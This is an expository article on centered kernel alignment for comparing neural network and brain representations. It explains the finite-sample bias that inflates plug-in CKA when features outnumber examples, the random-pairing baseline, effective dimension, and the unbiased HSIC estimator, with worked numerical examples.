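# Finite-Sample Bias and Significance Testing for Centered Kernel Alignment

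## What CKA measures and what is estimated from a sample

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two systems represent the same set of inputs. The systems may be two layers of one neural network, two networks with different designs, or a network and a brain region. A researcher shows both systems the same images, sentences or sounds, records the activity each input produces, and computes CKA from the two sets of recordings. In the common linear form, a score of 1 means that the two systems arrange the inputs in the same geometric pattern, apart from rotation and overall scale. A score of 0 means that no feature of one system covaries with any feature of the other.

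*Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced the quantity underlying CKA as a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) used a centered and normalized version to choose kernels for learning algorithms. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed this version for comparing neural networks and noted that its linear form is the same as the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier described in 1976.

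### From activity to a similarity score

Suppose a researcher presents the same n inputs, called examples, to both systems. The matrix X, with n rows and p1 columns, holds the first system's activity, and the matrix Y, with n rows and p2 columns, holds the second's. Each row is an example, and each column is a feature, such as a network unit, a neuron, a voxel of a brain scan or a sensor. Row i of X and row i of Y belong to the same example, but the columns have no natural correspondence, and p1 and p2 may differ.

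CKA avoids the need to match features between the two systems by first comparing examples within each system. The Gram matrix K = XX' (the prime marks a transpose) is n by n, and its entry (i, j) is the dot product of rows i and j of X. The entry is large when examples i and j have large values of the same sign on the same features. The second system's Gram matrix, L = YY', is also n by n, even if the two systems have different numbers of features, so K and L can be compared entry by entry.

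CKA centers the Gram matrices before comparing them. With H = I - 11'/n, where I is the identity matrix and 1 a column of ones, HKH is the Gram matrix of X after subtracting each feature's mean. Cortes and colleagues illustrated the need for centering with an example in which half the points are at (-1, 0) with label -1 and half are at (1, 0) with label +1. Position predicts the label perfectly, but if 1 is added to every entry of the kernel matrix for the points, the uncentered alignment between points and labels is only about 0.71. Centering removes this constant, which carries no information about the points, and the alignment becomes 1.

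The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, measures the raw agreement between the two centered matrices:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n - 1)²

The trace amounts to multiplying each entry of HKH by the matching entry of HLH and adding up all n² products. For dot-product Gram matrices the result also equals the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of X and every feature of Y, which makes its meaning plainer: HSIC is large when features in one system rise and fall with features in the other. It also depends on units of measurement. Doubling all the activity in X multiplies HSIC by four. CKA divides that dependence out:

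CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices, each flattened into a vector. Because these matrices are positive semi-definite, the sum of their elementwise products is never negative, and CKA lies between 0 and 1.

Rotating the features of either system, reordering its units or multiplying all its activity by a constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions of the activity more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because, as they proved, a similarity index unchanged by every invertible linear transformation must give the same score to all full-rank representations that have at least as many features as examples. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, has this defect. Some layers of convolutional networks are wide enough for this to matter, with more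 units than the training set has images. CKA remains well defined for such layers, but this does not guarantee that a sample gives an accurate estimate of it.

CKA owes much of its popularity to one test in the same paper. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting weights and checked whether each layer was most similar to the layer in the same position in another copy. Linear CKA was correct 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 1.4% to 15.1% for the variants of canonical correlation analysis.

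Other kernels can replace the dot product. The usual nonlinear choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(-d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance between two examples' activity and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples. According to Song and colleagues' *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (2007), HSIC with a linear kernel responds only to second-order dependence (covariances), whereas with an RBF kernel it can detect dependence of any form. The two kernels gave similar results in most of Kornblith's experiments, although a narrow bandwidth (0.2 of the median distance) lowered layer-matching accuracy to 80.6%. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe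 the linear kernel as virtually ubiquitous, and the arithmetic below uses it.

### A worked example with four inputs

In this example, the first system has one feature, the second has two, and both receive four inputs. The table gives each feature's recorded activity, followed in brackets by the value after subtracting that feature's mean.

| Example | X, feature 1 | Y, feature 1 | Y, feature 2 |
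|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (1) | 5 (2) | 3 (1) |
| 2 | 3 (1) | 3 (0) | 0 (-2) |
| 3 | 1 (-1) | 1 (-2) | 3 (1) |
| 4 | 1 (-1) | 3 (0) | 2 (0) |

In the centered Gram matrix of X, every entry is 1 or -1. Examples 1 and 2 behave identically, as do examples 3 and 4, so those pairs have the entry 1, and so does each example with itself. All other pairs have -1. The centered Gram matrix of Y is more varied:

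| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | -2 | -3 | 0 |
| 2 | -2 | 4 | -2 | 0 |
| 3 | -3 | -2 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 20. The same operation on X's matrix with itself gives 16, and on Y's with itself 100. Each of the three HSIC values is one of these sums divided by (4 - 1)² = 9, and the nines cancel, so

CKA = 20 / √(16 × 100) = 0.5.

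The covariance calculation gives the same result. The centered feature of X has dot products 4 and -2 with the two centered features of Y, and their squares sum to 4² + (-2)² = 20.

A score of 0.5 is a fair description of the data. Both systems put examples 1 and 3 on opposite sides, but the first treats example 2 exactly like example 1, while the second places it somewhere else. Of the sum of 20, 14 comes from the diagonal entries, which pair each example with itself, and 6 comes from pairs of different examples, a split that has large consequences later on.

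### Population CKA, bias and variance

The 0.5 is exact for those four inputs, but researchers usually want to know how similar two networks are on natural images in general, or how closely a model matches the visual cortex on the things people see. The inputs in the experiment are a sample from that larger set. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) note in *Centered Kernel Distance* that nobody can test every input in a domain such as natural images, even with an artificial network, where recording is easy.

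The target is therefore a second quantity, population CKA. Cortes and colleagues defined it separately from its sample version, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, use the same definition for neural data. Draw two inputs u and v independently from the source of inputs. Let k(u, v) be their similarity in the first system and l(u, v) their similarity in the second, both centered with the true means over the whole source. Then

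population CKA = E[k(u, v) l(u, v)] / √( E[k(u, v)²] · E[l(u, v)²] ),

where E denotes the average over all such draws. The numerator is the population HSIC. This definition treats the features of each system as given, an assumption that suits a network whose every unit is on record better than it suits a brain.

Plug-in CKA, which many papers call biased CKA, is the usual estimate of population CKA. It is computed by putting the sample's centered Gram matrices directly into the formula, as in the worked example. Cortes and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the gap between the estimate and population CKA is at most a term proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of examples halves the bound. The estimate therefore converges to population CKA as n grows, but the bound does not determine how far off it is at a given n, or in which direction.

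An estimate can be wrong in two ways. Bias is its average error: the mean of the estimate over many hypothetical samples, minus the population value. Variance measures how much the estimate scatters around its own mean from one sample to the next. The two add up to the expected squared error:

E[(estimate - population value)²] = bias² + variance

A small example shows both the bias and the variance. Suppose each input sets the single feature of X to +1 or -1 at random, and independently sets the single feature of Y to +1 or -1, so population CKA is 0. To keep the counting short, consider only samples of four inputs in which both features have two of each value. If X is 1, 1, -1, -1, Y has six equally likely orders. Two of them, the order identical to X and the order with every sign flipped, give a plug-in CKA of 1, and the other four give 0. The average score over these samples is 1/3, so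 the bias is 1/3. The variance is 2/9, a standard deviation of about 0.47, and the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3.

Repeating the four-input experiment a thousand times and averaging the scores would remove nearly all the scatter but not the bias. The average would still be close to 1/3, even though the two systems have nothing in common. Using more inputs reduces both errors. With 100 inputs instead of four, the same kind of counting gives an average score of 1/99.

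### Widths, sample sizes and comparisons

The bias of the plug-in estimate is smallest when each system has one feature, and it grows with the number of features. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of features, enough that the score can approach 1 even for unrelated data.

The numbers of examples and features vary widely between studies. The most favorable data sets have far more examples than features. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, a 2026 paper on representations inside networks, uses 25,000 examples in its similarity analysis of layers 1,024 and 2,048 units wide. Chun and colleagues analyzed recordings from two monkeys that viewed 20,000 photographs, with 1,046 electrodes in one animal and 960 in the other. Human brain imaging yields fewer examples because scanner time is expensive. Murphy and colleagues used functional MRI responses to 720 categories of object, and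 the regions they compared ranged from 60 voxels in one participant's left fusiform face area to 1,104 in another's primary visual cortex. Their magnetoencephalography data, which record the magnetic fields of brain activity, covered 1,854 images and 39 sensors, but each additional time step in the analysis window adds 39 features, so the width of the matrix is partly the analyst's choice.

The bias depends on width, so it can change the order of CKA scores as well as inflate them. This matters because researchers routinely compare scores across widths. Kornblith and colleagues plotted CKA for networks of increasing layer width. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, mapped CKA between all pairs of layers in networks of different width and depth, using an unbiased estimate of HSIC in place of the standard one. A neuroscientist who asks which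 brain region best matches a given network layer is comparing regions with different numbers of voxels. The plug-in estimate favors larger regions, so the ranking may partly reflect their sizes. Murphy and colleagues concluded that such scores are not directly comparable, after obtaining high plug-in values between network layers and matrices of random numbers.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), a larger claim that rests on the same kind of comparison, holds that neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models are usually wider, and that width alone raises similarity scores. When they corrected for this and for the number of layers searched, most of the apparent convergence in CKA and similar global measures disappeared. Agreement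 about which examples are close neighbors remained after the correction.

Interpreting a CKA score involves estimating how similar two systems are after correcting for finite-sample bias, and testing whether unrelated systems could produce a score that large by chance. The estimate relies on the unbiased estimator of HSIC and the debiased CKA built from it. The test usually shuffles which example of one system is paired with which example of the other. A debiased score of 0.03 from 20,000 stimuli may be far larger than chance would produce, while a score of 0.3 from 20 stimuli may not be.

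## Why the plug-in estimate rises when features outnumber examples

Suppose that two unrelated networks each have p features, far more than the experiment has examples, and that all the features vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of a network's Gram matrix pairs an example with itself and is a sum of p squares, so it is close to p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products that are negative as often as positive. These products mostly cancel, so the entry's typical size is √p. With 10,000 features, the diagonal entries are close to 10,000, and the others are mostly within 200 of zero.

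Dividing one network's Gram matrix by the number of features p does not affect CKA, and as p grows the result approaches the identity matrix I. Centering turns I into H, which has 1 - 1/n on the diagonal and -1/n elsewhere, where n is the number of examples. The other network's centered Gram matrix approaches a multiple of the same H, so the angle between the two matrices shrinks to zero and CKA approaches 1. Gröger and colleagues proved this limit for Gaussian features and any fixed n. In the limit each example resembles only itself, which is true in any system and so gives no information about what the two networks have learned.

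### Pairs of an example with itself

Population HSIC averages over pairs of inputs drawn independently from an unlimited supply, so a pair almost never contains the same input twice. The plug-in estimate sums over all n² pairs in the sample, including n that pair an example with itself. In the previous section's four-input example, these self-pairs contributed 14 of the total of 20.

Self-pairs are only a fraction 1/n of the terms, but each one is large. Suppose both systems have p independent features. The n diagonal entries of a Gram matrix have squares of about p², which add up to np². The n(n - 1) other entries have squares that average p, which add up to roughly n²p. The diagonal therefore accounts for about

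np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (n + p)

of the matrix's squared length. If the systems are unrelated, their diagonals agree almost perfectly and their other entries do not agree at all, so this share is also roughly the CKA score. It reaches one half when there are as many features as examples.

### The average score of unrelated Gaussian data

A more careful count includes centering and allows the widths to differ. The numerator of CKA, tr(KHLH), is the sum of the squared dot products between the centered features of X and those of Y. For independent Gaussian features with variance 1, each squared dot product averages n - 1. There are p1·p2 pairs of features, so the numerator averages (n - 1)·p1·p2. Gröger and colleagues derived the same quantity, divided by (n - 1)², to show that the squared sample covariances between unrelated representations do not add up to zero.

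The denominator needs the same sum for X with itself. The p1(p1 - 1) pairs of different features again contribute n - 1 each. The p1 pairs of a feature with itself contribute more, (n - 1)(n + 1) each, because the dot product of a column with itself is a sum of squares. The total is (n - 1)·p1·(n + p1), and the corresponding total for Y is (n - 1)·p2·(n + p2). Dividing gives

average plug-in CKA ≈ √( p1·p2 / ((n + p1)(n + p2)) ).

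The result is approximate because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratio, but this matters little with more than a few dozen examples.

Biologists had already met the problem with the RV coefficient, the older form of linear CKA. Smilde, Kiers and colleagues (2009), in *Matrix correlations for high-dimensional data*, wanted a single number for the relation between two large data sets from functional genomics, where an experiment measures thousands of genes or metabolites in a modest number of samples. As *A general index for linear and nonlinear correlations* recounts, they found high RV values in almost all comparisons in a study of gene activity, especially when the matrices had very different sizes and far fewer rows than columns. For two matrices of independent standard normal numbers they derived

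RV ≈ p1·p2 / √( (p1² + (n + 1)p1)(p2² + (n + 1)p2) ).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by √(p1·p2) turns this into the expression above with n + 1 in place of n. The extra 1 appears because Smilde and colleagues used uncentered random matrices, and centering removes one dimension from the examples. They assumed many more features than examples, but the count above does not need that assumption.

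The table gives the average score of unrelated data for 100 examples. In the last column, the second system has only 10 features.

| Features in X | Features per example | CKA, Y as wide as X | CKA, Y with 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

The formula is the geometric mean of p1/(n + p1) and p2/(n + p2), so a system with few features limits the inflation no matter how many features the other has. With 100 examples and 10 features in one system, the average cannot exceed √(10/110), or about 0.30.

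When the widths are equal, the average chance score depends only on the ratio of features to examples. Keeping it below 0.05 takes more than 19 examples per feature, or about 19,500 for a layer of 1,024 units. Comparing layers 1,024 and 2,048 units wide on 25,000 examples, as in the previous section, gives an average chance score of about 0.05. Chance scores can be much higher with brain data. With the 720 stimuli of Murphy and colleagues' imaging data and a hypothetical network layer of 512 independent features, a region of 60 independent voxels would score 0.18 by chance and a region of 1,104 would score 0.50. Real voxels are correlated, which lowers both figures.

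The Gaussian assumption matters less than the independence of the features. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated data with 128 to 4,096 examples and 128 to 2,048 features, drawing values from Gaussian and two heavier-tailed distributions. Plug-in CKA rose with the ratio of features to examples in all three cases.

### Inflation of real similarity

The plug-in score is also inflated when two systems share a signal. Gröger and colleagues analyzed a simple model in which each system has p features. Feature j of X is √ρ times a shared signal plus √(1 - ρ) times private noise, and feature j of Y has the same weights and shared signal but its own private noise. All signals and noises are independent standard normal variables, so matching features have correlation ρ, other features are uncorrelated, and population CKA is c = ρ². Gröger and colleagues proved that the plug-in score still tends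 to 1 as p grows with n fixed. The counting argument also gives the score's approximate value at any width.

Only the numerator changes. The p(p - 1) pairs of non-matching features contribute n - 1 each, as before. For a matching pair, the dot product of the centered columns has mean ρ(n - 1) and variance (n - 1)(1 + ρ²), so its square averages

ρ²(n - 1)² + (n - 1)(1 + ρ²) = (n - 1)(nρ² + 1).

Adding the p matching pairs to the p(p - 1) others gives (n - 1)·p·(nc + p). The denominator is still (n - 1)·p·(n + p), so

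plug-in CKA ≈ (nc + p) / (n + p).

This is a weighted average of the population value c, with weight n/(n + p), and 1, with weight p/(n + p). The bias is p(1 - c)/(n + p), which is largest for unrelated systems and zero for identical ones.

Such an estimate can rank two pairs of layers in the wrong order. Suppose the layers in one pair have 256 features each and a population CKA of 0.5, and those in another have 4,096 features each and a population CKA of 0.1. With 500 examples, the narrow pair scores (250 + 256)/756 = 0.67 and the wide pair scores (50 + 4,096)/4,596 = 0.90. The table shows how the two scores change as the number of examples grows.

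| Examples | 256 features, population CKA 0.5 | 4,096 features, population CKA 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 20,000 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The order is correct only above about 4,500 examples, and at 20,000 the wide pair's score is still 2.5 times its population value.

For layers of equal width, the plug-in estimate preserves the order of the similarity scores on average, but it multiplies the differences between them by n/(n + p). With 4,096 features and 500 examples, this factor is 0.11, so population values of 0.1 and 0.5 become scores of 0.90 and 0.95. A researcher comparing many wide layers this way would find them all highly similar and hard to tell apart.

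Subtracting the average score of unrelated data does not correct the estimate, because the self-pairs inflate both the numerator and the denominator of CKA and the subtraction corrects only the numerator. In the example, that average is 256/756 = 0.34 for the narrow pair, so the subtraction gives 0.67 - 0.34 = 0.33, while the true value is 0.5. In this model, dividing the difference by 1 - 0.34 recovers 0.5.

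### Effective dimension

Gröger and colleagues call this effect the width confounder, a name that fits for independent features, but width itself is not the cause. Copying every column of X ten times gives ten times as many features but only multiplies the Gram matrix by ten, which leaves CKA unchanged. Inflation can also occur with a single feature. If the feature takes a different value for each example, an RBF kernel with a very narrow bandwidth gives a Gram matrix close to I, so two unrelated features of this kind score close to 1.

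In both cases, the score depends on how many directions share the variance. The participation ratio measures this number. For a centered Gram matrix HKH it is

PR_K = (tr HKH)² / ‖HKH‖²,

where ‖HKH‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In terms of the matrix's eigenvalues, which for a linear kernel are proportional to the variance along each principal direction, the participation ratio is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. If m directions carry equal variance and the rest carry none, it equals m. If one direction carries nearly all the variance, it is close to 1. It can never exceed n - 1, because centering leaves at most n - 1 directions, and with a linear kernel it cannot exceed p either. The term effective dimension refers to this quantity.

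The average score after randomly reordering the examples of one system, called the random-pairing baseline, depends on the data only through the two effective dimensions:

random-pairing baseline = √( PR_K · PR_L ) / (n - 1).

The formula is exact for any data and any kernel, provided that neither centered matrix is zero, and the proof takes a few lines:

1. Reorder the examples of the second system in every possible way and average the resulting versions of HLH. Each diagonal position receives every diagonal entry equally often, so every diagonal entry of the average is tr(HLH)/n.
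2. Each off-diagonal position likewise receives every off-diagonal entry equally often. The rows of a centered matrix sum to zero, so the off-diagonal entries sum to -tr(HLH), and each one in the average is -tr(HLH)/(n(n - 1)).
3. A matrix with these entries is H multiplied by tr(HLH)/(n - 1).
4. The average numerator of CKA is the trace of HKH times this matrix, which equals tr(HKH)·tr(HLH)/(n - 1).
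5. Reordering moves the entries of HLH around without changing their squares, so the denominator ‖HKH‖·‖HLH‖ is the same for every order. Dividing by it gives the formula.

Most of the inflation comes from the diagonal entries, which by steps 1 and 2 supply a fraction (n - 1)/n of the average numerator, or 99% with 100 examples. The rest comes from centering, which makes the off-diagonal entries slightly negative on average in both matrices.

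*Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) gives this result for the RV coefficient, credits it to Kazi-Aoual and colleagues, and concludes that unrelated data yield high values when the sample is small or the matrices are "very multi-dimensional". Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) restated it for CKA in *From Plato to Aristotle*.

In the four-input example from the previous section, CKA was 0.5, which is only slightly above the baseline given by the formula. The effective dimensions are 4²/16 = 1 for X and 14²/100 = 1.96 for Y, so the baseline is √1.96/3 = 0.47. Of the 24 possible orders of the inputs, 16 give a CKA of 0.5 and the other eight give 0.4. The two systems did place some inputs similarly, but a random pairing would usually have produced the same score. When each system has a single feature, both effective dimensions are 1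 and the baseline is 1/(n - 1), which is why the averages found earlier for unrelated features were 1/3 and 1/99.

A wide layer with a few dominant directions therefore has a low baseline. Suppose one direction carries 90% of the variance in each of two layers with 4,096 features, and the rest is spread thinly. The effective dimension is about 1/0.9² = 1.2, and with 500 examples the baseline is 0.002, compared with 0.89 for 4,096 independent features. Two examples far out on the same side of a dominant direction have a dot product as large as either has with itself, so the diagonal no longer stands out from the rest of the matrix, and agreement between the two diagonals contributes little to the score. The low baseline does not make CKA a better summary of such layers, because the score is close to the squared correlation between their dominant directions and the other directions hardly affect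 it.

The Gaussian formulas survive correlated features with one substitution. Let D1 and D2 be the effective dimensions that the two systems would have with unlimited examples. Repeating the count for Gaussian activity with any pattern of correlations gives

plug-in CKA ≈ (nc + √(D1·D2)) / √( (n + D1)(n + D2) ).

When the features are independent, D equals p and the earlier formulas apply. For the wide pair in the ranking example, an effective dimension of 20 instead of 4,096 would lower the score at 500 examples from 0.90 to 0.13, close to the population value of 0.1. The effective dimensions are therefore a better guide than the number of columns alone to how far to distrust a published score, and a researcher can compute them from the same Gram matrices as CKA.

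Shi and colleagues compared language models from four families with 17 vision models on 1,024 image-caption pairs, and used the formula to compute the baseline for each language-model layer from its effective dimension. All layers of a given language model have the same width, so their baselines against the same vision layer differ only because of effective dimension. For three of the four families, Shi and colleagues used the features of each model separately to forecast how high the best-matching layer would score by chance, before they computed any score involving the new models. In every family, the chance level of the best match followed the largest layer baseline.

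Gröger and colleagues argue against relying on closed-form corrections because these formulas depend on the data's distribution and fail under the preprocessing that researchers use in practice. This objection applies to the Gaussian formula, which would badly misjudge a layer with correlated features, but not to the random-pairing baseline, whose effective dimensions are computed from the matrices after all preprocessing. That baseline is only an average, so deciding whether a particular score is unusually high also requires knowing the spread of scores around that average.

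### Noise that raises the score

Adding noise that is equally strong in every direction makes a representation carry less information about the inputs, but it also raises the baseline, the score that unrelated data would get. The noise spreads the variance more evenly, which raises the effective dimension. The baseline is proportional to the square root of each representation's effective dimension, so quadrupling one of them doubles the baseline.

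Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) ran into this effect in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, while studying how to summarize a language model's internal activity. They gave the model Qwen3-14B 1,024 captions from a Wikipedia data set, each with an instruction to imagine what the scene would look like. The model generated 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each caption, and they averaged its final-layer activity over those tokens. They compared the result with the activity of DINOv2, a vision model, for the 1,024 matching images. Before computing similarity, they clipped extreme feature values and scaled each example to unit length.

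Wang and colleagues mainly used debiased CKA, which estimates the numerator and denominator without the self-pairs. The average over generated tokens scored 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the best single token and 0.18 for the average over prompt tokens. Averaging cancels noise, so the gain could come from smoother data rather than better content. To test this, they made 100 noisy copies of the averaged representation by adding random noise of equal strength in every direction. They scored the copies against the images with captions and images correctly paired, then again with the pairs shuffled.

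When Wang and colleagues added noise, the plug-in CKA score rose even with shuffled pairs, where there was no correspondence left to detect. With debiased CKA, the noisy copies scored lower than the original when the pairs were correct. When the pairs were shuffled, their scores scattered around the original's, so smoothing alone did not produce a gain.

Wang and colleagues say that shuffling, like noise, raises plug-in CKA. The exact baseline explains the effect of noise but gives no reason to expect the same effect from shuffling alone. Shuffling leaves both effective dimensions unchanged and should lower the score of a matched pair to the baseline. The increase more likely comes from the noise added to the shuffled pairs. Under either explanation, plug-in CKA can be higher for the noisier of two representations, so it is unsuitable for judging whether averaging over tokens helps.

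## The unbiased estimator of HSIC

Leaving the self-pairs out of the plug-in estimate is the right idea, but deleting the diagonals of the two centered Gram matrices does not fully remove them. Centering subtracts sample means, and each mean includes the example it is subtracted from, so the self-pairs still affect every remaining entry.

### Averaging over distinct examples

An example with one feature shows how the diagonal entries of a Gram matrix cause bias. Suppose the feature is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the goal is to estimate the average dot product of two independent inputs, which is the squared mean, 1. With two examples, x1 and x2, the Gram matrix contains x1², x2² and two copies of x1·x2. Across the four equally likely samples, the average of all four entries is 0, 1, 1 or 4, with a mean of 1.5. The average of the off-diagonal entries, x1·x2, is 0, 0, 0 or 4, with a mean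 of 1, which is the true value.

HSIC needs three averages of this kind. Chun and colleagues write the population value in terms of uncentered kernels, which avoids the unknown true means. If u, v and w are independent inputs,

HSIC = E[k(u, v) l(u, v)] - 2 E[k(u, v) l(u, w)] + E[k(u, v)] · E[l(u, v)].

The same-pair average, E[k(u, v) l(u, v)], compares the two systems on one pair of inputs. The shared-example average, E[k(u, v) l(u, w)], compares them on two pairs that share an input. The separate-pairs average, E[k(u, v)] · E[l(u, v)], uses two pairs that share no inputs, so it involves four inputs.

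Expanding the trace in the plug-in formula gives the same three pieces, each averaged over every choice of examples, including choices that use an example twice. (This version divides by n² instead of (n - 1)².) Chun and colleagues worked out the effect on the same-pair average, which comes out too large by

(1/n) · ( E[k(u, u) l(u, u)] - E[k(u, v) l(u, v)] ).

For two unrelated systems with 1,000 independent features of variance 1, k(u, u) and l(u, u) are both close to 1,000, so the first expectation is about a million and the second is zero. With 100 examples, the error is about 10,000, while the population HSIC of either system with itself is only 1,000.

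Averaging only over choices in which all the examples differ removes the bias. Statisticians call such an average a U-statistic, with U for unbiased, and Chun and colleagues trace the principle to a 1948 paper by Hoeffding. Any two, three or four different examples are independent draws, so every term has the correct expectation. The terms share examples, but this affects only the variance, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations whether or not the terms are independent.

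### The formula of Song and colleagues

Summing directly over all choices of four different examples is slow, because 720 stimuli give about 270 billion choices. Song, Smola and colleagues used a formula that needs only a few sums over the Gram matrices in *Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization* (2012). They wanted to select the features of a data set that depend most strongly on its labels, and had published the estimator in their 2007 paper on the same problem.

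Let K0 and L0 be the uncentered Gram matrices with every diagonal entry set to zero. Define three sums:

- a = tr(K0 L0), the sum of K_ij L_ij over all i ≠ j;
- b = 1'K0 L0 1, the dot product of the row sums of K0 with the row sums of L0;
- c = (1'K0 1)(1'L0 1), the product of the two matrices' totals.

These sums include repeated examples. In b, the two pairs share one example, but their other examples may also be the same, and those cases add up to a. In c, the two pairs can be the same pair, in either order, which contributes 2a. They can also share exactly one example, in any of four ways, which contributes 4(b - a). Subtracting these terms gives the sums over distinct examples.

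| Quantity | Different examples needed | Sum over distinct examples | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-pair average | 2 | a | n(n - 1) |
| Shared-example average | 3 | b - a | n(n - 1)(n - 2) |
| Separate-pairs average | 4 | c - 4b + 2a | n(n - 1)(n - 2)(n - 3) |

Dividing each sum by its number of terms gives an unbiased estimate of the matching expectation. Combining the three with weights 1, -2 and 1 and collecting the multiples of a, b and c gives

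unbiased HSIC = [ a + c / ((n - 1)(n - 2)) - 2b / (n - 2) ] / ( n(n - 3) ).

This formula comes from Song and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues used it for neural networks. Its term in a mostly reflects the same-pair average, its term in b the shared-example average, and its term in c the separate-pairs average. The match is approximate because removing repeats puts some of a into all three estimates and some of b into two. Only the whole bracket, divided by n(n - 3), is unbiased.

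The estimator needs at least four examples because the separate-pairs average uses two pairs with no example in common. With three examples, the formula divides by zero.

The formula never uses the diagonals of the original Gram matrices. On average, independent noise of equal strength in every direction adds only to those diagonals, so it doesn't change the average of unbiased HSIC.

### The same estimator from centered matrices

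Most CKA code already has centered Gram matrices, and the estimator has a convenient form in terms of them. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Centering does not change the estimate. It replaces K_ij with K_ij + c_i + c_j, where c_i depends only on example i. The estimator is linear in K, so it is enough to show that a matrix with off-diagonal entries c_i + c_j contributes nothing. Let α be the average of c_i L_ij over i ≠ j, and let β be the average of c_i L_jq over distinct i, j and q. The same-pair average is then 2α, the shared-example average is α + β and the separate-pairs average is 2β. The combination is 2α - 2(α + β) + 2β = 0. The same argument applies to L.
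2. From here on, K and L are the centered matrices, with diagonal entries k_i and l_i. Every row of a centered matrix sums to zero, so after the diagonal entry is removed, row i of K sums to -k_i and row i of L to -l_i. Therefore a = Σ K_ij L_ij - Σ k_i l_i, where the first sum now covers all pairs, while b = Σ k_i l_i and c = tr K · tr L.
3. Substituting these into the formula of Song and colleagues collects Σ k_i l_i with the coefficient -(1 + 2/(n - 2)) = -n/(n - 2).

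The result is

unbiased HSIC = [ Σ K_ij L_ij - (n/(n - 2)) Σ k_i l_i + tr K · tr L / ((n - 1)(n - 2)) ] / ( n(n - 3) ).

In the four-input example from the first section, the sum of K_ij L_ij over all pairs is 20. The diagonal entries of K are all 1 and those of L are 5, 4, 5, 0, so Σ k_i l_i = 14 and the traces are 4 and 14. The unbiased estimate is (20 - 2 × 14 + 56/6)/4 = 1/3, compared with a plug-in value of 20/9, or about 2.2.

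Rearranging the bracket shows what the estimator removes. With k̄ and l̄ for the average diagonal entries, the bracket equals

Σ K_ij L_ij - tr K · tr L / (n - 1) - (n/(n - 2)) Σ (k_i - k̄)(l_i - l̄).

The quantity tr K · tr L / (n - 1) is the average numerator over all reorderings of the examples, derived in the previous section. The last sum measures whether the same examples lie far from the mean in both systems, as happens when a few striking images produce strong activity in each. This sum averages to zero over all reorderings, so unbiased HSIC also averages to exactly zero, for any data. But the sum can be large for the observed pairing, and subtracting only the average over reorderings leaves it in the score.

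### Computing cost

Once both Gram matrices are computed, every form of the estimator takes O(n²) operations. Code does not need to compute the matrix product K0L0, because a uses only the products of matching entries and b uses only the row sums.

For linear kernels, the centered form can be computed without the Gram matrices. Once each feature's mean is subtracted from X and Y, Σ K_ij L_ij is the sum of the squared entries of X'Y, a p1 by p2 matrix. The term k_i is the squared length of row i of X, and tr K is the sum of those squared lengths. With 25,000 examples and layers 1,024 and 2,048 units wide, a Gram matrix has 625 million entries (about 5 gigabytes in double precision), while X'Y has 2.1 million (about 17 megabytes). Forming the two Gram matrices takes about 1.9 trillion multiplications, or half that if the code exploits their symmetry, while forming X'Y takes about 52 billion.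 When there are more features than examples, as in most brain imaging, using the Gram matrices usually takes less memory and computation.

This shortcut doesn't work for nonlinear kernels such as the RBF kernel. *Nyström M-Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2023) describes the quadratic runtime as a bottleneck in large applications and proposes a faster approximation that also handles more than two sets of variables.

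### U-centering

*Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (Székely and Rizzo, 2013) arrives at the same arithmetic through distance covariance, a measure of dependence built from the distances between examples instead of kernel values. A distance matrix already has a zero diagonal, since every example is at distance zero from itself. To use the method with a Gram matrix, which does not, one must first replace K with K0.

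Let r_i be the sum of row i of K0 and g the sum of all its entries. U-centering produces a matrix A with zeros on the diagonal and, for i ≠ j,

A_ij = K_ij - r_i/(n - 2) - r_j/(n - 2) + g/((n - 1)(n - 2)).

Ordinary centering has the same shape, with n in place of n - 2 and n² in place of (n - 1)(n - 2). The altered divisors make each row of A sum to zero even though its diagonal entry is zero. If B is the U-centered version of L0, then

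unbiased HSIC = Σ A_ij B_ij / ( n(n - 3) ).

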